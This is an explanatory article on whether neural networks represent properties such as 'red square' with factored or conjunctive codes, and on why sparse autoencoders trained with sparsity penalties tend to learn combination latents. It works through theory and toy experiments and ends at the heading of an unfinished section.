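# Factored codes and conjunctive codes: does a neural network represent "red square" as one feature or two?

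## Two ways to represent a coloured shape

A neural network can represent an input with several properties, such as a red square, using a factored code or a conjunctive code. In a factored code, the network has one internal pattern for red and another for square, and the pattern for a red square is the sum of the two. In a conjunctive code, the red square has its own pattern, which need not resemble the pattern for a red circle or a blue square. Psychologists and computer scientists were already comparing such schemes in the 1980s. The comparison has mattered more in practice since about 2023, when researchers began to break the internal states of large networks into long lists of components. The two codes should produce quite different lists, and the usual tools may produce a list that doesn't match the code the network uses.

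### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before it. For a given input, the activations of a layer with 1,000 units form a list of 1,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Training adjusts the connections between units but produces no record of what the numbers mean.

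Most attempts to supply the key start from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network encodes a property of the input as a direction in this space, and encodes several properties together by adding. A property that a network represents in this way is a feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

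where x is the activation vector, each v is the vector of one feature (with length 1), and each a is the strength of that feature in the present input. If the feature vectors stand at right angles to one another, or nearly so, the strength of a feature is easy to read: multiply x and v entry by entry and add up the products. This sum is their inner product.

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a similar example with images, in which the sum of a network's vectors for separate images of an elephant and a pink ball approximates its vector for an image with both. This regularity is surprising in a highly nonlinear system.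 But it doesn't show which of the two codes the network uses, because the pink ball enters the sum as one item, and the sum would be the same whether pink and ball were two features or one.

Defining "feature" does not settle the question either. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions and tentatively prefer the one on which a feature is anything a sufficiently large model would dedicate a neuron to. They also point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which is the difficulty with coloured shapes.

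A layer of 1,000 units can represent more than 1,000 features through superposition. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually orthogonal directions, so the network stores the features along directions that are not all orthogonal. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the inner products for its neighbours are slightly off zero, as if those features were faintly present too.

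Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small network. It compressed a list of feature values x into a narrower layer, h = Wx, and then reconstructed the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, and all the features active most of the time, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the network represented more than two, using overlapping directions. This worked because sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and a negative b followed by the ReLU removes small amounts of interference. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

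Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, which is when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Superposition can cause polysemanticity, but *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes. The simplest is that the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. Each neuron then takes part in several features, even though there are no more features than dimensions. The question about red squares is therefore about directions, and examining neurons one by one will rarely answer it.

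### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds thousands of features in superposition, researchers need a way to find each feature's direction. They most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that they train on the activations of the network they want to interpret.

The SAE has an encoder and a dictionary. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list of numbers z = ReLU(Ex + c), where E and c are learned. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, as the units of an SAE are known. The dictionary holds one direction d for every latent, and the SAE uses it to rebuild the original vector as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, plus a constant. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in x. Training adjusts all of this to make the following quantity small, on average over a large set of activations:

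‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sum in the right-hand term is the L1 of the latents, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction loss. Some variants directly limit the number of active latents, which is called the L0. Implementations normally fix the length of the dictionary vectors, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors. Training uses no feature labels, but researchers hope that each latent will come to stand for one feature of the network, so that a person can name it by inspecting the inputs that activate it.

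That hope has some theoretical support. Elhage and colleagues describe sparse coding, the older field from which the method comes, as probably the most natural mathematical way to undo superposition. Wattenberg and Viégas give an idealised case in which it works. If m feature vectors have random directions and each is active independently with probability 1/m, a capable dictionary-learning method will recover them from a large enough sample. Coloured shapes do not fit this case because their colour and shape features are not active independently. Anything red also has some shape, and an object that is red all over is never also blue.

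### Five colours and three shapes

Suppose a network processes images that each show one object. The object is red, green, blue, black or white, and it is a circle, a square or a triangle. Colour and shape are the factors, meaning properties that can vary separately, and their combinations give fifteen kinds of object.

In a factored code the network has eight vectors, five for the colours and three for the shapes, and the activation for a red square is

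x(red square) = v(red) + v(square)

The network also uses this red vector for red circles and red triangles. In a conjunctive code, the network has fifteen vectors, and the activation for a red square is u(red square), a direction used only for that combination.

Both networks produce fifteen distinguishable activations. One could even describe the factored network in conjunctive terms, by defining u(red square) as v(red) + v(square) and doing likewise for the other fourteen combinations. The codes differ in whether the fifteen vectors are built from eight parts, which can be true to a degree. The interaction term is what remains of a combination's vector after subtracting the vectors of its factors. In a purely factored code, it is zero for every combination. A network might well have strong colour and shape vectors and also a sizeable interaction term for a few combinations that matter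 for its task.

### Thorpe's four codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate the range of codes between "local" and "distributed", terms long used as opposites in neuroscience and the study of neural networks. A local code gives each thing its own neuron, while a distributed code represents it by a pattern over many neurons. Thorpe drew four codes, which Olah (2023) relates to superposition in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*. Both consider only neurons that are either on or off. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a chapter also called *Distributed Representations*, had given a reason for a restriction of this kind. A single unit with unlimited precision could carry unlimited information, so we would learn nothing by counting units.

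With fifteen objects the codes look as follows.

| Code | What has its own pattern | Units needed | Units on for one object | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 15 colour–shape pairs | 15 | 1 | no |
| Semi-local | 5 colours, 3 shapes | 8 | 2 | no |
| Semi-distributed | 5 colours, 3 shapes | 5 | 2 to 4 | yes |
| Highly distributed | 15 colour–shape pairs | 4 | 1 to 4 | yes |

The local code has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red square or red circle. It has no neuron for red, and Olah argues that it has no red feature either, even though a linear classifier could easily learn to predict redness by adding the activations of the three neurons for red shapes.

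The semi-local code is the simplest form of factored code. It has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates two neurons.

In the semi-distributed code the features are again colours and shapes, but they share neurons. In Olah's illustration, neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square. Five neurons can represent five colours and three shapes if the colours are the patterns A, B, C, A+B and B+C, and the shapes are D, E and D+E. Neuron B is polysemantic, since it is on for three colours, but the pattern for a coloured shape is still the sum of its colour pattern and its shape pattern.

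The highly distributed code gives each of the fifteen objects a number and writes it in binary on four neurons. A red square might be 1001 and a red circle 0110, so the patterns have nothing in common that marks both objects as red. Thorpe's own version had four colours and four shapes, and its sixteen objects used every binary pattern available on four neurons.

Olah claims that these codes differ in two separate ways, composition and superposition, rather than along a single scale from least to most distributed. With composition, the network describes an object through independent features that combine. With superposition, it represents more features than it has neurons. The local code has one active neuron and needs many neurons in total. The semi-local code, which has two active neurons and needs fewer in total, uses composition without superposition. The highly distributed code may have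 all four neurons active and needs the fewest. It uses superposition without composition, because its features are colour–shape pairs, as in the local code.

So the local and the highly distributed code are both conjunctive, and the other two are both factored. How tightly a network packs its features therefore doesn't indicate whether those features are conjunctive or factored. Elhage and colleagues had noticed the same ambiguity a year earlier in how neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use "distributed representation". In a real network, a conjunctive code would probably represent the fifteen combinations as nearly orthogonal directions spread over many neurons, among thousands of other directions, rather than use one neuron per combination.

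### What each code makes easy

A factored code generalises to combinations that were absent from training. If training included red circles and blue squares but no red squares, the network already has vectors for red and for square, and later layers already have the connections to respond to each. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this kind of generalisation with apes. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from all the active units, including those that chimpanzees share with gorillas, so its predictions about gorillas change without further training. A local code has no shared units to support this generalisation, so a new combination needs a new unit with suitable connections. Such a unit can be hard to find. Hinton and colleagues estimate that in a population of a million units, each with random connections to ten thousand others, the chance that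 any unit connects to all six units in a given set is one in a million.

A factored code also makes the network easier to understand, because someone who knows the eight vectors knows how it represents every combination. Olah thinks this is close to a precondition for understanding large networks, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts.

The conjunctive code works better when later layers must respond to particular combinations of colour and shape. A linear readout is a neuron in the next layer that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. It can pick out any set of objects from a local code by giving the chosen neurons a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. With fifteen neurons there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, such sets. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles,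 but not for black triangles or white circles.

A linear readout of a factored code cannot accept the black circle and the white triangle while rejecting the black triangle and the white circle. Each object's total is a score for its colour plus a score for its shape. The two pairs have the same combined total, because each pair contains black, white, circle and triangle once. If both objects in the first pair pass the threshold, at least one in the second pair must pass it too. Hinton and colleagues gave this argument in 1986 for points in a plane, with x- and y-coordinates in place of colour and shape, and concluded that arbitrary associations may need what they named conjunctive encoding.

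A readout from a factored code can still detect red squares if red and square each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5. It can detect everything red, or everything that is red or square. But it cannot select combinations that cross over, as in the black-and-white example. Without a threshold, it also cannot give one combination a value of its own. Suppose the network should store that a red triangle signals danger, while red things and triangles in general do not. In a plain weighted sum, any value assigned to red triangles carries over to red squares and blue triangles.

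Hinton and colleagues' ape example seems to avoid this problem because each ape's representation has a part that distinguishes it as well as a part it shares with the other apes. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and later that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, corrections can confine the first fact to chimpanzees. A red triangle in a purely factored code has no distinguishing part, so confining a fact to red triangles would require an interaction term.

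However, most tasks do not require a complete conjunctive code. Hinton and colleagues show this with a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. Units for single letters cannot separate the words from the non-words, for the reason just given. Units for the pairs "wi" and "le", together with the unit for the final "g", are enough, so the network does not need a unit for every word. Similarly, a network with eight units for colours and shapes could add one for black circles and one for white triangles and leave the other thirteen combinations factored.

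A factored code has a binding problem when a scene contains two objects. It represents a red triangle and a blue square by adding the vectors for red, triangle, blue and square, which gives the same sum as a blue triangle and a red square. A local code avoids this because different neurons activate in the two scenes. Wattenberg and Viégas survey several ways to solve the problem while keeping the code factored. The simplest multiplies each object's vector by its own matrix before adding, r = Ax + By, so that "red" in the first slot and "red" in the second point in different directions. Elhage and colleagues do not address the problem, which does not arise with one object per image.

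The highly distributed code has the same features as the local code but loses most of its flexibility. For example, red circles and red squares might have the patterns 1100 and 0011, and blue circles and blue squares 1010 and 0101. Each colour's two patterns add up to 1111, so by the earlier argument no linear readout can tell red from blue. Later layers would need a nonlinear step to recover even a single colour. The code also has no way to represent an object between two others, such as a square with rounded corners.

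### How much fits

Olah supports the claim of two axes by counting patterns. A set of m on–off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features combine freely, so that any subset of them may be present, each of the 2ⁿ subsets needs its own pattern, so n can be at most m. If exactly one feature is present at a time, each feature needs only one pattern, so m neurons can represent 2ᵐ features. Eight neurons can therefore represent eight features that combine freely, or 256 that never combine. Composition and superposition use the same limited set of patterns, so a network that uses more of them for one has fewer for the other.

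The count doesn't account for how the next layer retrieves the information. Eight neurons can store 256 items, but a linear readout can't retrieve most of them, and Olah notes that retrieval needs a nonlinearity. The argument gives an upper limit on storage but doesn't predict what training will produce.

Real properties mostly fall between the two extremes. For example, a colour can combine with a shape but not with another colour. The eight neurons of the semi-local code can form 256 patterns, but the fifteen objects use only fifteen of them; no object turns on the neurons for red, green and triangle together. Olah calls the unused patterns holes, and a network can store other features in them. The semi-distributed code does this on a small scale by using the pattern A+B for green, which is safe only because the colours represented by A alone and B alone never occur together. In general,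 features can both combine and overlap as long as few are active at once.

The number of features a layer can hold in superposition depends on what "few" active features means. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, shows that one can recover n features, with at most k active, from a number of dimensions that grows as k·log(n/k). If k stays fixed as n grows, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is the case Olah mentions. Elhage and colleagues instead give each feature a fixed probability of being active, so doubling the number of features doubles the number active at once. The number of features then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though the ratio is higher when features are rarer. A layer that describes one object at a time is closer to the case with fixed k.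 At the other extreme, a population of visual neurons representing white noise would have to represent every spatial frequency at once, and superposition would fail.

### The network's code and the dictionary's code

None of this establishes which code a particular trained network uses. That question is also separate from which code the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder contains after training on the network's activations.

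A sparse autoencoder's latents can differ from the features of the network it is trained on. Fifteen latents, one for each coloured shape, can reconstruct a factored network's activations without error, because the latent for red squares can have v(red) + v(square) as its dictionary direction. Eight latents, one for each colour and each shape, would reconstruct them equally well, but two would have to be active for every image instead of one, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A latent that responds only to red squares is therefore weak evidence that the network has a separate direction for red squares.

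Wattenberg and Viégas describe a related mismatch. If a layer holds two objects in the form x + Ay, a dictionary-learning method is likely to return two vectors for every feature, v and Av, although both represent the same concept in different positions. They consider it an open question how often real networks do this. A dictionary can also make the opposite error, listing only colours and shapes when the network has a direction for each pair. That error is easier to see because the eight latents cannot reproduce the interaction terms, and whatever they miss remains as reconstruction error.

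## Theory: why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

Eight factor latents and fifteen combination latents reconstruct a factored network's activations equally well, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. For images of single objects, the penalty is lower for the combinations. *MetaSAEs* (2026) notes that neither reconstruction nor sparsity directly penalises a latent that blends several features, so nothing else in the objective offsets this advantage.

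### The cost of one red square

Suppose v(red) and v(square) are orthogonal and each have length 1, and the network represents a red square as their sum. An SAE with one latent for red and one for square activates both with strength 1, so its L0 and L1 on this input are both 2.

An SAE with a latent for red squares can reconstruct a red square using only that latent. By Pythagoras, v(red) + v(square) has length √2, or about 1.41. The latent's dictionary vector points the same way and has the usual fixed length of 1, so the latent's activation must be 1.41. Its L0 is 1 and its L1 is 1.41, whereas separate latents for red and square give an L1 of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, so the combination latent lowers the loss by 0.59λ on every red square. The advantage shrinks with λ but remains for any λ above zero.

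With k factors instead of two, the factor latents have an L0 and an L1 of k, while a single combination latent has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of √k. For nine factors, the L1 is 9 with factor latents and 3 with a combination latent. However, combination latents require a larger dictionary. If each of four factors has ten values, the factored dictionary needs 40 latents and the complete combination dictionary needs 10,000. An intermediate dictionary that joins the four factors into two pairs needs 200 latents and has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2.83, so even a moderate increase in width can make the code sparser (own arithmetic).

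For single objects, no dictionary can have a lower sparsity penalty than one with a latent for every combination. Each active latent is like a step on a path from the origin to the activation vector, and its activation is the length of that step. The total length of the steps can't be less than the straight-line distance, and a single latent pointing directly at the vector achieves this minimum.

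A commenter on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, an early experiment on this question, remarked that the same mechanism is behind the hope that sparsity will find features at all. The L1 penalty is low when latents point where the activations lie. In Wattenberg and Viégas's idealised case with, say, 1,000 features, each active independently on one input in a thousand, any given pair occurs on about one input in a million, so a latent for the pair would barely reduce the penalty. With coloured shapes, the activations never lie along red alone, because every red input also has a shape.

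The SAE's encoder must also be able to compute the combination latents with only a weighted sum and a ReLU. It can do this for one object at a fixed strength. If the latent for red squares has encoder weights √2·(v(red) + v(square)) and a bias of −√2, it gives 1.41 for a red square and exactly zero for red circles, blue squares and everything else (own arithmetic).

### When one feature implies another

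A combination latent usually takes up an extra place in the dictionary, but not always. Suppose every triangle in the data is red, while other shapes come in all colours. The SAE can then use two latents either way, with one for red and one for triangles, or one for red things other than triangles and one for red triangles.

Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the L1 penalty favours the arrangement with the red-triangle latent. They call this feature absorption, because the more specific latent takes over the direction of the general feature and the general latent does not fire. In their proof, the general feature f and the specific feature g are perpendicular unit vectors, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general latent has encoder weights f − δg and dictionary vector f. The specific latent has encoder weights g and dictionary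 vector g + δf.

When both features are present, the input is f + g. The general latent then has activation 1 − δ and the specific one has activation 1, so the SAE's output is

(1 − δ)f + (g + δf) = f + g

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the L1 is 2 − δ. Inputs with f alone have an L1 of 1 whatever δ is. If both features ever occur together, the average L1 is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is inactive whenever the specific one fires.

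The dictionary vector g + δf is longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction in L1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the L1 for f + g equal to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds (own arithmetic). Chanin and colleagues also observe absorption in SAEs that limit the number of active latents and have no L1 term. When one latent represents what would otherwise take two, such an SAE can activate another latent to reduce its error elsewhere.

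### A common pair against a rare feature

Colours and shapes do not generally imply each other, so a latent for a pair may take the place of a latent for something else. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, considers a layer with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature would have its own latent. Till argues that training may instead produce one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together, leaving none for feature 3.

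This dictionary omits feature 3 entirely, even as part of a combination. Its third latent is a combination, but someone inspecting the inputs that activate it may mistake it for a single feature.

The sparsity gain depends on the latents for features 1 and 2 staying off when the pair latent is on. This requires inhibitory (negative) encoder weights, which let each feature suppress the other's latent. One commenter supplied weights and biases that work. Adapted to the notation used here, the latent for feature 1 computes ReLU(a − b), where a and b are the strengths of features 1 and 2, and the latent for feature 2 computes ReLU(b − a). The pair latent computes √2·ReLU(a + b − 1). If each strength is either 0 or 1, exactly one latent fires whenever either or both features are present.

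The obvious objection is that leaving out feature 3 increases the reconstruction error. Till replies that the gain in sparsity can outweigh this if feature 3 is rare enough and the penalty strong enough. One can put numbers on "enough" (own arithmetic). Let features 1 and 2 occur together in a fraction q of inputs, and feature 3 in a fraction r, all with strength 1 and at right angles. The pair latent saves 0.59λ each time the pair occurs. Each occurrence of feature 3 adds 1 to the squared error, but the SAE also avoids the penalty λ that a latent for it would have incurred. The dictionary with the pair latent has the lower loss when

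0.59λq > (1 − λ)r, or equivalently λ > r / (r + 0.59q)

If the pair is ten times as common as feature 3, the threshold for λ is about 0.15. If it is a hundred times as common, the threshold is about 0.017. (The exact thresholds are slightly higher, because an L1 penalty also pulls the activations of the latents somewhat below their correct values.)

A lower λ may therefore bring feature 3 back. Till doubts that this solves the problem, since a low penalty also allows the SAE to represent features by arbitrary mixtures of latents, which the penalty was meant to prevent. He sees no reason to expect a setting that avoids both failures. The threshold in the formula also depends on relative frequencies, and features in a real layer presumably differ widely in frequency, so a λ low enough for one rare feature will be too high for a rarer one. Once the dictionary has room for the pair and feature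 3 together, both reconstructions are exact, and lowering λ no longer changes which has the lower loss.

A stronger penalty doesn't always lead to more specific latents, though. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold above which one general latent gives a lower loss than several specific ones. Its example is a family of concepts such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members. Each member's vector is a shared fruit direction of length 1 plus a part of its own, which has length α and is at right angles to everything else. Suppose k members are active, and the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent. A separate latent for each member reconstructs the input exactly, with a total penalty of λk. A single fruit latent reduces the penalty to λ but loses the members' own parts, which adds α²k to the error. The fruit latent therefore gives the lower loss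 when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two active members with α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5. With only one active member, the fruit latent never gives the lower loss. The sparser solution here is the more general one because a single fruit latent can replace the latents of several members that are active at once.

### A wider dictionary

The other natural remedy is to add latents. With four latents in Till's example, the SAE could presumably represent all three features as well as the pair. But this relies on features 1 and 2 keeping fixed proportions. If their strengths vary independently, training may use the fourth latent for a second mixture of the two, perhaps with more of feature 1, and still leave out feature 3. In a realistic layer, many groups of features would occur together with varying strengths. Some of the mixtures would be more common than some single features and would probably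 get latents first. Even in a dictionary wide enough for everything, the single features would be hard to find among mixtures with slightly different meanings.

The benefit of adding a latent for another mixture depends on how sparsity is measured (own arithmetic). Suppose feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.5. The latent for an equal mixture can't reproduce this vector alone, and its best approximation leaves a tenth of the vector's squared length as error. Adding the latent for feature 1 removes the error. The pair latent then has activation 0.71 and the latent for feature 1 has activation 0.5, giving an L1 of 1.21, against 1.5 for separate latents. The L0 is 2 in both cases. A new latent for this exact mixture would reduce the L0 to 1 but the L1 only to 1.12. When the features' strengths vary independently, a single pair latent therefore loses its L0 advantage but keeps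 much of its L1 advantage. Chanin and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires, but weakly, as a correction to the specific one.

Taken to the extreme, the argument counts against sparsity as a goal. One commenter on Till's post noted that an infinitely wide SAE with unlimited data could have a latent for every possible activation. Reconstruction and sparsity would both be perfect, but the dictionary would have discarded all the structure in the data. Till questioned whether a one-layer encoder could do this, since a latent for one direction would also respond to strong inputs in nearby directions. The commenter's broader point holds either way. Low reconstruction error and high sparsity are useful at practical sizes, but they aren't the ultimate goal of a dictionary. Till thought the argument explained why larger SAEs have more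 specific latents, and proposed penalising overlap between dictionary vectors.

### Several colours and several shapes

So far each input has had at most one value of each factor. Several values can be active together when an image shows several objects and the network adds up all their colour and shape vectors. If p colours and s shapes are present, and a combination latent fires for every pairing of them, then p × s latents are active, compared with p + s in a factored dictionary. With one colour and any number of shapes, the combinations still have the lower L0. With two of each, both dictionaries use four latents, and adding more colours or shapes gives the factored dictionary the lower L0.

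A counterexample from a discussion among interpretability researchers uses two sets of nine features, with three active in each set on average. The combination dictionary has 81 latents and an L0 of 9, while the factored dictionary has 18 latents and an L0 of 6. A well-tuned SAE should therefore learn the 18 factors. A sparsity penalty favours combinations only when they give the sparser dictionary, which may or may not match the network's own code.

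But one weakness of the 9-against-6 result is that it assumes all nine combination latents fire (own derivation). If all six active features have equal strength, an ideal coder, free to choose any set of latents for each input, could match each active colour with a different active shape and use only three combination latents. If the strengths are unequal, it needs at most five, as long as the colours and the shapes have the same total strength. It can match a colour with a shape up to the smaller of their two strengths, then repeat with what remains. Each match uses up at least one feature and the last uses up two, so five matches are enough for six features. With an ideal coder, the combination dictionary would therefore still be sparser.

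An ordinary SAE encoder can't do this matching. The activation vector contains no information about which colour goes with which shape, so the encoder would need a convention, such as numbering the colours and the shapes and pairing them in order. Under that convention, the latent for colour 2 with shape 2 should fire if colour 1 and shape 1 are both present, because colour 2 and shape 2 are then both second, or if both are absent, because they are then both first. It should stay off if only one of colour 1 and shape 1 is present. This is the crossing pattern from the black circles and white triangles, which no weighted sum with a threshold can pick out. The encoder can easily detect that colour 2 and shape 2 are both present, but if each latent does only this for its own colour and shape, all nine fire.

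The amortisation gap is the distance between the code an encoder finds and the best available code. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard encoder always has such a gap when up to K features are active, with K at least 2, and the layer has fewer dimensions than features but enough for ideal sparse coding to recover them. Their theorem doesn't quite cover the matching problem, because it assumes that each activation has a unique sparse code, and here several matchings give the same vector. But the cause is similar, because the encoder treats each latent separately while the best code requires choosing latents jointly. Replacing the encoder after training may not help much. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that running an iterative sparse-coding algorithm on an SAE's finished dictionary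 still did worse than a method that learned its own dictionary, so the SAE's dictionary was also part of the problem.

The counterexample's other weakness is that it measures sparsity by L0. If all nine combination latents fire, each needs an activation of only √2/3, or about 0.47, because each colour is spread over three latents. The L1 is then 4.24, compared with 6 for the factors. The ideal matching with three latents has the same L1, since each of its latents needs an activation of 1.41. With equal strengths, an L1 penalty therefore favours combinations even where L0 favours factors. The counterexample applies most directly to SAEs that limit the number of active latents, and less to those trained with the L1 penalty that Till had in mind.

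### Is a combination also a shorter description?

Combinations may win only because L0 and L1 are crude measures of simplicity. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing between SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then the latents' activations for every input. By this criterion, the best SAE among those with the same reconstruction error is the one with the shortest total message.

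Ayonrinde and colleagues motivate their description-length criterion with two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. A factored dictionary has a latent for each. A split dictionary has one latent for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both. The split dictionary has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. To calculate the description length, they code each latent separately, so a latent that is on with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, its entropy.

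If A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, independently, the factored dictionary needs 0.94 bits per input and the split dictionary needs 0.95. With the same individual frequencies, but with A and B occurring together on 8% of inputs, the factored dictionary still needs 0.94 bits, while the split dictionary needs 0.69 (own arithmetic). By this measure, a combination should get its own latent only if its parts are sufficiently correlated.

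Description length also penalises very wide dictionaries, because identifying an active latent takes more bits when there are more of them. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an upper bound of L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits, where D is the number of latents and B is the precision of each activation. For an SAE trained on the small language model GPT-2, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits of precision, this comes to about 1,405 bits per token. They compare it with a dictionary that has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, for which they report 13,993 bits. They appear to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still worse than the ordinary SAE, but by much less. They also trained SAEs on handwritten digits. When they compared these at equal error, the sparsest dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits, while the dictionary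 with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length does not favour factors for coloured shapes when each latent is coded separately, even if colour and shape are entirely independent. The table gives the number of bits needed to describe one object when all combinations are equally likely and strengths are fixed (own arithmetic).

| | 2 colours, 2 shapes: factors | 2 colours, 2 shapes: combinations | 5 colours, 3 shapes: factors | 5 colours, 3 shapes: combinations |
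|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent coded separately | 4 | 3.25 | 6.36 | 5.30 |
| One choice named per factor, or one combination named | 2 | 2 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 4 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

The result differs from that for A and B because the colours exclude one another. If the object is red, it follows that it is not blue, but coding each latent separately sends both facts. This wastes more information in the factored code, which has two sets of mutually exclusive latents, than in the conjunctive code, which has one.

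A more sensible code would name one colour and one shape. With two of each, that takes one bit for the colour and one for the shape. Naming one of the four combinations also takes two bits, so the combinations lose their advantage. Which description is shorter then depends on the size of the dictionary. With two colours and two shapes, both dictionaries have four latents, so the descriptions are equally long. With five colours and three shapes, the factored dictionary has eight vectors to send instead of fifteen, so it gives the shorter description overall.

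This advantage is small when there is a lot of data. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the sender transmits the dictionary only once, so most of the bits for a large dataset go to the activations. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, at 7 bits per number, seven extra vectors take 49,000 bits, or 0.05 bits per input over a million inputs. If the sender codes each latent separately instead, the combinations save 1.06 bits per input, which makes up for their larger dictionary after about 46,000 inputs (own arithmetic).

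Whether combinations give a shorter description therefore depends mainly on whether the code can use known relations between latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately so that people can understand each one on its own, but they also consider codes that use such relations. In their example, the sender transmits "bird" only after "animal" is on. This is always shorter than using separate latents for birds and for other animals, despite its higher L0. Naming one colour and one shape is a code of the same kind, but it requires knowing in advance that red and blue belong to one factor and square and circle to another. A standard SAE does not provide this grouping.

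## Experiments on dictionaries with known underlying features

The theory identifies the dictionary with the lowest loss, but training may not find it. Researchers test this on synthetic activations. They choose a direction for each feature, decide how often and how strongly it is active, add up the active directions, and train an SAE on the sums. They can then compare the learned dictionary with the true features, usually by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 when a latent points along a feature and 0 when the two are at right angles. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

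### Two colours and two shapes

An early experiment, from 2024, took its design from Olah's coloured shapes. It used two pairs of features, which we can call red and blue, and square and circle. Every input had one colour and one shape, and the four combinations were equally common. The experimenters first trained a small network, of the kind Elhage and colleagues used, to compress the four feature values into two dimensions. The network put red and blue at opposite ends of one axis, and square and circle at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. Each feature was active on half of the inputs, so this was superposition without sparse features. It worked because the two features on each axis never occurred together. The hidden layer was just a weighted sum of the inputs, so its code was factored by construction.

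The experimenters then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations, using five learning rates (training step sizes) and five values of λ from 0.01 to 1. In the first version of the data, an object's colour and shape always had the same strength, which varied from input to input. They trained five SAEs on this data at one of these settings. All five had mostly combination latents, and only one had any latent along a planted feature. Changing the learning rate and λ did not reliably help.

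In the second version, the strengths of colour and shape varied independently. The SAEs found the combinations more cleanly than before at almost every setting, even though a latent for red squares can't reproduce a strongly red but faintly square object by itself. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low λ found the four planted features, but other runs reached a lower loss with combinations.

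The L1 penalty accounts for this result (own arithmetic). If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, the L1 norm is a + b for factor latents and √2 times the larger of a and b for combination latents. For example, a strongly red, faintly square object activates the red-square latent and, more weakly, the red-circle latent, which cancels the excess "square" because circle points the opposite way. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average L1 norm for factors is 1. The average for combinations is 0.94 if the two strengths are independent and 0.71 if they are equal.

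Combinations had the larger advantage in the first version of the data, but the SAEs found them less cleanly there. Till pointed out in the comments that most of those SAEs had missed the best solution to their training objective. He suspected that training was getting stuck because there were so few dimensions and parameters.

The experiments also included inputs with only a colour or only a shape. When these made up 75% of the data, the planted features appeared more often, but at some settings even the best run had combinations. There was no clear trend with the learning rate or λ. The L1 penalty can't explain the remaining combinations. Combination latents give an input with only a colour √2 times the L1 that factor latents do, so factor latents have the lower average L1 once single features make up more than about 22% of inputs. At 75%, the averages are 0.63 for factors and 0.77 for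 combinations (own arithmetic, assuming that the network kept colour and shape at right angles). The SAEs with combinations had therefore probably converged to a worse solution than the factored one.

Finally, the experimenters tested Till's proposal to penalise overlap between dictionary vectors. They tried two forms of a penalty on cosine similarity, and neither helped. Neither could have helped much in this setting, because the four combination directions are the four feature directions rotated by 45 degrees. The cosine similarities within each set are therefore identical, and the penalty is the same for both. In a larger layer with all the features at right angles, the latents for red squares and red circles would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the penalty would discourage them. The experimenters cautioned that the failure might be specific to their small model.

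### Could any method have found the factors?

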